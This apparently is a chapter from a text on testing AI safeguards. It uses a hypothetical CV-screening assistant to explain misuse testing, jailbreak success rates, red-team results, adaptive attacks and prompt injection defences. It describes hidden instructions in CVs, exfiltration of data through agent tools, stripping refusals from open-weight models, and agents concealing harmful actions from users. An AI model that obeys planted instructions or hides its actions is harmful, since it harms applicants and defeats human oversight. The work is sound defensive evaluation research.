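Gilmer and colleagues make the strongest case against the standard test, which uses changes too small for people to notice. They looked for a real product whose attackers need such changes and found no compelling example. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Pirates who stream a boxing match visibly crop the picture to evade detection, because viewers don't mind. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but reads ordinary signs less well could make the car less safe.

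Rando and colleagues accept that small-norm robustness is a simplified problem but argue that it is necessary for security. An attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one, so a system that fails on tiny changes is not secure. The narrow problem also has a clear definition of success, so researchers can compare defences and expose bad ones, as in the table above. They add that if the field cannot solve this problem after a decade, it is unlikely to solve vaguer ones.

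Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. The small-norm test has been valuable for research because many of the failed defences would probably still look good without it. As a product requirement, it provides weak evidence unless the attacker has to stay within the limit. Passing it also doesn't show that a network has learned to see as people do, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes from a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

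Hiring comes closer than most fields to needing invisible changes, because a recruiter reads the top-ranked CVs and might reject one that looks odd. But the recruiter has no earlier version to compare it with, so an applicant can choose any wording, layout and file structure, provided the result looks like a normal CV. Gilmer and colleagues call this a "non-suspicious input". For the recruitment assistant, the company should replace $\varepsilon$ with that condition. Testers would keep an applicant's qualifications fixed and change anything else. They would count an attack as successful if the CV's score rose enough to put it on the shortlist and a recruiter who read it noticed nothing wrong.

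## Testing resistance to misuse by users

An applicant can influence the recruitment assistant only through the documents they send, but a recruiter can type requests into it and reword them after each refusal, as often as they like. The software company has to find out how hard it is for a recruiter to get the assistant to identify applicants over fifty, for example, and whether the safeguards against this also block legitimate work.

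### Building a misuse test

The company first lists the outcomes that the assistant must never produce. "Discrimination" is too vague to score, so the list might name an estimate of an applicant's age, a ranking that takes pregnancy or religion into account, and an invented reason for rejecting someone. Testers then write requests that aim at these outcomes, say 200 in all. (This figure and all later ones for the assistant are illustrative.)

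Each forbidden request in a test needs a legitimate counterpart. Recruiters may have to check that applicants for a lorry-driving job meet the legal minimum age, and a safeguard that reacts to any mention of age would hinder them. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Every model gets one score for risk and another for refusing the harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would get an excellent risk score.

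The attackers can be programs, experts or a crowd. Programs can easily make thousands of attempts, while people are better at inventing approaches that nobody has programmed. The company also has to decide what the attackers know and what resources they have. It might give two experts 40 hours each, ordinary recruiter accounts and a written description of the safeguards. Few recruiters would have that much time or skill, but a method that an expert finds can spread to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

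Finally, a judge decides whether each output produced a forbidden outcome. Suppose the assistant replies that it can't estimate ages, but adds that one applicant left school in 1985. A judge that only looks for refusal wording would count this as a success for the safeguards, although the recruiter can now estimate the applicant's age.

People can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so large tests usually use a language model to judge them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) used language models to write a marking scheme for each dangerous question and to check how much of it an output covered. It counted an output as harmful if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would get.

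### Testing the layers separately and together

Systems usually combine several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check the request, the output or both. Account measures limit how much a user can do and let the provider suspend users who keep trying to misuse the system. The recruitment assistant uses a licensed language model that already has refusal training, and the software company adds a filter and account measures.

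If the company tests only the complete assistant, a strong layer can hide a weak one. Suppose refusal training stops 98% of attacks and the filter stops half of the rest, so that 1% get through. The model's developer then releases an update whose refusal training stops only 80%. With the same filter, 10% of attacks succeed. If the company had also tested the filter separately, it would have known how much it depended on the model.

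Testing each layer of defence separately doesn't show whether the layers miss the same attacks. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they coincided. Cunningham and colleagues combined an ordinary filter with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal signals. The probe's results overlapped less with the filter's than a second filter's did, and the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone.

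Attacks can also exploit gaps between layers of defence. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a safeguard from the AI company Anthropic, used one filter for requests and another for outputs. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found harmful exchanges in which the request and the output each looked harmless on its own, so the newer system checks them together.

Account measures need a longer test, since they work only over many attempts. The testers should use ordinary accounts for days or weeks and record when the company notices them. These measures work better for the assistant than for a public chatbot, because each recruiter belongs to a paying employer and can't easily open a new account after a suspension.

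### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between attempts and tasks can change the result enormously. If each attempt succeeds with an independent chance $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is, as for the randomly reworded CVs earlier, one minus the chance that all of them fail:

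$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. If the testers made 100 attempts at each of the 200 forbidden requests, the company could report that the same safeguards failed in 1% of attempts or for 63% of requests.

The formula no longer holds when some requests are much easier than others. Suppose 2 of the 200 requests succeed every time and the other 198 never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, still only 1% of the requests have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful prompts while raising the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly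 flat except at the highest settings, while the success rates of individual prompts became far more varied. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often repeated attempts will succeed.

A recruiter may also learn from each refusal what triggers the filter. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first, so the formula underestimates the overall chance of success. Suspending accounts lowers that chance by limiting the number of attempts. If the company suspended an account after five failed attempts, the chance of success at $p = 1\%$ would be only 4.9% per account, provided that the filter detected all five. The company should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts directly instead of calculating the later figures from the first.

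### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real successes and count harmless outputs as successes. If $r$ is the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts, the measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the true success rate is 1% for the assistant's current version and 2% for a new one, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes in both. The current version explains its refusals at length and mentions ages, which leads the judge to count 3% of its harmless outputs as successes. The new version refuses briefly, and the judge makes this mistake on only 0.5% of its harmless outputs. The measured rates are then 3.9% for the current version and 2.3% for the new one, so the new version wrongly appears safer. To detect this, people should check a random sample of outputs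 from each version, including those the judge considered harmless.

Jailbreak prompts often leave odd material in the output, which can cause a judge to score it incorrectly. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a method that removes this material before scoring, and reports 97.27% accuracy on its own benchmark. At that accuracy, the judge still misclassifies nearly 3 outputs in 100, which is a large error when the true success rate is 1%.

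A model can also comply with a request without giving useful help. Cunningham and colleagues measured how Claude Opus 4 performed under two attacks that hide the content of a conversation from filters. Its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A judge that only checks whether the model answered would treat both attacks as equal to having no safeguards. For the assistant, by contrast, even a poor guess at someone's age could lose that person an interview, so the company should count wrong guesses as failures too.

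### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The first condition rules out comparing a success rate based on one attempt per request with one based on the best of 100 attempts. That would be like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Larger samples don't solve the problem, because the two rates measure different things.

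*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that choices about attempts and aggregation can change the conclusions even within a single benchmark. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that different judges use different definitions of success, so apparent progress from one paper to the next may partly reflect a change of judge.

A "universal jailbreak" is an attack that works on many different harmful requests, which makes it much more dangerous than one that succeeds only once, but organizations apply different thresholds for the term. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in one field. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack on Anthropic's final system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight of their questions. An attack that got such answers to seven of the eight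 would pass FAR.AI's threshold but would not contradict Anthropic's claim.

### The effort that experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers models released up to October 2025 and measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, it recorded how long its experts took to find one for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours for the second, which required a new attack and about 40 times the effort.

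This is good evidence of progress, but it covers only two systems, in the field that developers defend most heavily. The institute found it much easier to get answers to many other requests, even from the same model. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). The strength of safeguards seems to depend mainly on how much work a developer puts into them. The software company therefore can't assume that a more capable language model will be harder to misuse, or that one with strong protection against biological weapons will refuse to guess ages.

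In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 on requests about weapons of mass harm and cyberattacks. They randomly combined publicly available methods into 1,000 attacks and had experts assemble another 500. The report defines cost as the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

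| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives the $14,000 estimate. It also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every field tested, but the technical report requires an attack to work in only one of the five fields.

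Expert guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. But the experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had exposed. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five fields, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company with a small budget could therefore use automated search to find where its safeguards are weakest, but the resulting success rate could be far below what an expert would achieve.

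The zeros don't rule out successful attacks. By the rule of three used earlier for unreadable files, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the share that would work is below about 0.3%. FAR.AI's methods allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a uniform sample, up to 300,000 working combinations could remain. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

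An update can strengthen a model's safeguards in one field without strengthening them in others. The expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A developer that compared the two versions only on biology would have reported a clear improvement and missed the lack of progress in the other fields.

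### Classifier safeguards and false refusals

A classifier safeguard is a filter trained on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. It can be effective, but it takes computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic's original 2025 system increased the computing power needed by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Its newer system checks every conversation with a probe that uses little computing power and sends only about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more.

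Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack successive versions of their system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
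|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in added compute is the clearest result. If the older system in this table also added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the newest adds less than 1%.

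The evidence on refusals is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original's 0.38%, but the version of the older design that they tested themselves had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from changes other than the final design, such as a different blocking threshold.

The gain in security is plausible but uncertain. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the older design. But with only one vulnerability found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the older design's rate.

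The choice of testers also affected the results. The paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The newest system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks in the programme, which is a substantial test but doesn't show what the same outside experts would have achieved.

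An average refusal rate can hide which users are refused most often. Most people never ask about pathogens, so if the rate is 0.05% over all traffic, it could be much higher for biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the filters they compared it with.

When misuse is rare, even a filter with a low rate of false refusals can block more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose recruiters send the assistant 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are forbidden. A filter that blocks 95% of the forbidden requests and 2% of the others would stop 95 forbidden requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. About 95% of refusals would therefore be mistakes, and some of the recruiters affected might move their work to a general chatbot with no safeguards for hiring. Reporting refusals alongside attack success, as Jiang and colleagues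 recommend, would make this problem visible.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Like earlier defences for image classifiers, many defences for language models have failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and third-party instructions. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

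The defences used four approaches: adding protective instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. None of the defences was robust. Against one of the training methods, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant of the four filters let 71% of attacks through. Against a defence that relied on a secret, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

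Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of tasks and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while in every case at least one participant succeeded. A test with only automated attacks would therefore have missed almost a third of the weaknesses. Because the participants' successes were pooled, the result doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

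The study offers limited evidence about commercial products because its 12 defences included a commercial filter from Google but not Anthropic's classifiers, and the researchers mostly tested each defence alone. They caution against comparing the rates between defences because the tests differed. They still see some value in filters, which can stop attackers who make little effort.

The main lesson for the software company is to keep two sets of attacks. Rerunning a fixed set after every update shows whether an old weakness has returned. To support any claim about security, the company also needs new attacks from people who know the current safeguards, as with the filter for manipulated CVs. It should also separate its data by attacker, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they tested classifiers only on conversations from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. If the same tester's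 attacks were in both the training and test data, the filter might learn that person's habits and appear more effective than it is.

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because attacks can fool an automatic judge as well as a safeguard. The company should do the same, at least for the attacks that determine whether the assistant passes.

### Models whose weights are public

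Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and can then retrain it or switch off the filters around it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't repair copies that others have already downloaded. Tests of an open-weight model's original safeguards therefore apply only to people who leave them in place.

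If the software company built the assistant on an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, recruiters still couldn't remove the safeguards, but the company would have to supply the filters and monitoring that a closed model's developer often provides. If employers could install the assistant on their own machines, their technical staff could alter the model, so the company would have to assume in its misuse test that no safeguards remained.

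Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that further training or compression can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A company that trained the model on old hiring decisions could see the model's ranking accuracy improve and not notice that it had begun to answer questions about age. The company has to repeat the misuse test after such training, on the exact file it intends to install.

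For an open-weight model, the more important measurement is what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. If it could then give serious help with a biological weapon, better refusal training would do little to reduce the risk. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

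### Public safety benchmarks

Companies choosing a language model can now consult several public tests. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench with Microsoft and other partners on 1 December 2026. It combines shared risk definitions, tests, and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also uses the definitions in a safety index, which tests how models respond to both harmful and legitimate requests. Help Net Security's account of the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper lists five risk categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

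On the same day, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it had developed with NVIDIA. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. This independence matters because NVIDIA sells AI models, and it is somewhat reassuring that one of NVIDIA's models did worst on a test in the tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which is another reason to test more than one attempt.

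The software company could use these results to rule out poorly protected models before it tests the complete assistant. But a suite like Model Risk Bench makes it easier for developers to tune their models to the tests, because it offers both the tests and the training to improve the results. Scale AI publishes 500 of its adversarial prompts and withholds the rest to keep them out of training data.

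### Whether a safeguard can break, or what breaking it costs

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by whether a strong attacker can defeat it, however much effort that takes, which is the usual standard in computer security. They would not call a defence secure if someone could overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for a day. In their view, a good test is one in which researchers try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. The standard is strict but clear, and it prevents researchers from presenting the failure of a weak attack as evidence of a strong defence.

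FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute measure how much money or expert time it takes to defeat a system's safeguards, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The institute defeated every system it tested, so such a verdict would have been the same for the system that took 10 minutes and the one that took 7 hours, and developers would have got no credit for the improvement. The institute adds that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay dangerous uses and give governments and others time to prepare before cheaper models become as capable.

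A cost estimate depends on the method of attack. The estimates of $58 for Grok and at least $14,000 for the two strongest models assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools, and a better method could cost less. Once one person has paid to find a universal jailbreak, others can also copy it for almost nothing. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how quickly the developer notices and blocks a new jailbreak.

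When a company is deciding whether to release a product, the time and money an attack takes are the more useful measure, as long as the company compares them with what the attacker stands to gain. A recruiter can estimate an applicant's age from graduation dates in a minute, so hardly anyone would spend seven hours making the assistant do it. But a group that wanted help with a biological weapon might willingly spend $14,000 to get it.

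## Testing resistance to instructions hidden in content

In a prompt injection attack, an applicant writes instructions into a CV, the recruiter uploads it in good faith, and the language model follows the instructions. The software company can suspend the account of a recruiter who knowingly misuses the assistant, but an applicant can carry out this attack without an account. Refusal training offers little protection, because a request to give someone a high score is harmless in itself and is a problem only because it comes from the applicant.

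### Why models mistake content for instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to treat it as data, but the mark is only more text, and the model may still follow instructions in the CV.

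David C therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. The possible harm depends on those powers. The recruitment assistant can currently produce only scores and short reasons, so the worst result is that one applicant gets an undeserved interview and another loses a deserved one.

Suppose the company also let the assistant search the applicant database and send e-mails. A planted instruction could then make it look up other applicants' medical details and send them to the attacker. This theft requires the assistant to read an outsider's text, have access to private data and be able to send data out. Without the e-mail tool, it might still read the records, but it would need another way to send them. The tests in *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, count data theft as successful only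 if the agent both obtains the private information and passes it to the attacker's tool.

### Setting up the test

An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions with tools such as e-mail or a browser. The usual test for agents is AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes, each run pairs a user's legitimate task with a planted instruction with a different goal. A program then checks which actions the agent took and what they changed. The first score is the attack success rate, defined here as the share of attacked tasks in which the agent's actions achieved the attacker's goal.

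The second score is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, which testers measure with and without attacks. Like the harmless prompts in a misuse test, it helps reveal a system that looks secure only because it does too little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which no attack succeeded, but the records showed that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details, so some of the apparent security may have been inaction.

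*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) sets conditions for a valid test. The planted instruction has to be in a part of the input that exists. If the company's test program adds it to a covering letter and the application has none, the attack fails for a reason unrelated to security. The check must also avoid counting ordinary behaviour as a successful attack. A strong applicant might reach the shortlist anyway, so the company should plant its instructions in applications that would otherwise be rejected.

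### What the benchmarks have found

Current models resist the standard AgentDojo attacks well, but they do worse when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the standard planted instructions in 0.8% of cases on the first attempt and 2.3% within three attempts. When the instructions called for an incorrect result close to the user's task, the rates were 13.7% and 32.4%. Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant to these attacks of the seven models tested, at 3.4% and 7.5%. Hiring resembles the harder case because the recruiter wants a score for the applicant and the applicant wants a different score.

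Attacks also become much more effective when the attacker can revise them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed instruction and then with up to 64 attempts adapted to the agent's responses. Four of the seven show the pattern:

| Model | Fixed instruction | After adaptation | Adapted, goal is an action | Adapted, goal is a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
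| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

A company that chose a model by the first column would pick Kimi K2 over Sonnet 5, even though Kimi K2 is far weaker. The last two columns are more worrying for hiring, because the agents resisted instructions to take an action better than instructions to give a false answer, and the score an assistant gives an applicant is a kind of answer. However, the attacker in this test could keep trying until a program confirmed success. An applicant who learns only whether they got an interview would find this much harder, unless they had a copy of the assistant to practise on.

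### Public competitions

Unlike *BrowseSafe++*, which tested attacks without a human crowd, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Instructions hidden in content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions that participants gave the model directly.

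*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition focused on hidden instructions, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

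The 2025 rates look much worse, probably in part because of how the organisers counted. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, but the 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, so the 12.7% must have been calculated on a different basis. In the later competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

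Low success rates per attempt also hide how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on the weak Qwen3 VL model succeeded against Opus 4.5. A company that tests its product with old attacks should therefore use ones that worked on the strongest models available. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

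Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of real-world security. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But each attack had to work in a single turn. Participants also spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios.

### System cards, by number of attempts

Some developers publish injection results in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's July card for a benchmark of hidden instructions:

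| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. In December, Gray Swan's public tracker gave comparable figures for 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant at 2.3% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the least at 94.3%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

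An agent's resistance to hidden instructions also depends on the setting in which it works. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain within 30, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

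By July, attacks on Opus 5 had succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With no failures in 129 independent scenarios, the rule of three still allows a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Sonnet 5's results also give reason for caution, because they varied widely between tests. Attackers succeeded in 5.9% of cases within 15 attempts on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, but in 30.66% within 64 adapted attempts on *BrowseSafe++*. The tests differ in more than the number of attempts, but a buyer who had seen only the first figure would have greatly underestimated the second.

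### Training and filters

Some defences are meant to stop the model from following planted instructions. Developers train it on examples of attacks, mark outside content as data, or add filters for suspicious text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models so the company can find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had reached the limit of what common robustness tests can measure.

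These defences reduce the success rate but don't bring it to zero, and those that are useful against one attempt can be of little use against a persistent attacker. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. With 200 attempts against the screen-operating version of Opus 4.6, they only reduced the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%.

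Training can also be too specific to certain attacks. Meta trained its Meta-SecAlign model to resist prompt injection. In *On Task, Off Track*, standard attacks succeeded against it 1.6% of the time on AgentDojo, while attacks that aimed at an incorrect result close to the user's task succeeded 9.6% of the time, and 21.5% within three attempts.

David C particularly warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. In hiring, such a filter would also harm honest applicants, since it might well flag a security engineer whose CV describes work on prompt injection.

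### Limiting what the agent can do

The other kind of defence limits the consequences when an attacker fools the model. David C cites a rule from an online discussion: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An applicant can't read other people's applications, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads that applicant's CV.

He also cites CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to invite the five highest-ranked applicants. One model, which sees only this request, writes a plan to get the ranking, take the first five names, look up their addresses and send the standard invitation. A second model, which has no tools, reads the CVs and can only return the values the plan needs. An ordinary program runs the plan and checks, before each action,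 where the data came from and where they may go. A CV can't add a step that searches medical records, because the model that writes the plan never reads the CV.

Microsoft's FIDES likewise controls the flow of information through an agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes its protection as deterministic, meaning it follows fixed rules instead of relying on the model's judgement. This protection depends on the rules and software being correct, but an attacker can't get round it just by rewording the hidden instructions.

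A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible, because it can't open an unexpected attachment or change course based on something it reads. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss for an agent that handles payments, but it could be larger in work where each step depends on what the last document contained.

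These designs also prevent only unauthorised actions, not false answers, which were the easier goal for attackers in *BrowseSafe++*. If a planted instruction raises an applicant's score enough to put them in the top five, the recruitment assistant sends the invitation as planned. An assistant that only scores CVs still needs the first family of defences.

### Solving the problem or containing it

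Developers and security agencies mostly expect to limit prompt injection rather than eliminate it. David C thinks it may never be preventable as completely as SQL injection, and advises organisations not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, argue that training alone is not enough and call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent.

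Attack success rates have fallen, and a low enough rate may be acceptable for a task with limited stakes. Future models may be able to separate data from instructions reliably, but developers can't yet prove that a model does. Results with adapted attacks are also poor enough that an agent with access to money or medical records should have limits that don't depend on the model.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States take a stricter position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have the fewest privileges its task requires, and should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. Organisations should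 start with little autonomy and extend it gradually. The agencies recommend injection filters, but say that controls on inputs only "partially mitigate" the risks.

The guidance also calls for human approval of high-stakes actions, which works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. In the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final message also met the test's criteria, such as hiding the attack. A recruiter who relied on the assistant's summary to approve e-mails could miss one that contained another applicant's data.

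Hiring is sensitive and not low-risk, so a company that followed the guidance literally would not turn the recruitment assistant into an agent with access to e-mail and the applicant database. The guidance largely doesn't apply to the current version, which takes no actions of its own, but that version has the same underlying weakness.

### A planted instruction in an application

The software company takes 1,000 applications that the assistant leaves off the shortlist, and testers add a hidden instruction to a copy of each. (All figures for the assistant are again illustrative.) An attack succeeds if the altered application reaches the shortlist. The testers know how the assistant works but, like most applicants, have no copy of it to practise on. They succeed with 40 of the 1,000 applications, or 4%.

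The company then adds a control in which one model copies each applicant's qualifications, jobs and dates into a fixed form, and a second model scores the form without seeing the CV. This keeps planted instructions away from the scoring model, but they can still cause the first model to enter a false qualification. New testers, who know about the form, succeed with 10 of 1,000 applications, or 1%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 5% before the change and about 0.5% to 2% after it, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

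The company also has to repeat its test on clean applications, where the assistant agreed with the expert panel 94% of the time. If the control lowered that figure by even one point, it would probably do more harm than good. If 1% of CVs contain hidden instructions, as the vendor's files cited in *ResumeShield* suggest, then 100,000 applications include 1,000 attacks, and the control prevents about 30 undeserved places on a shortlist. A one-point drop in agreement would add about 1,000 wrong decisions. The balance would change if applicants learned that the trick worked and many more of them tried it.

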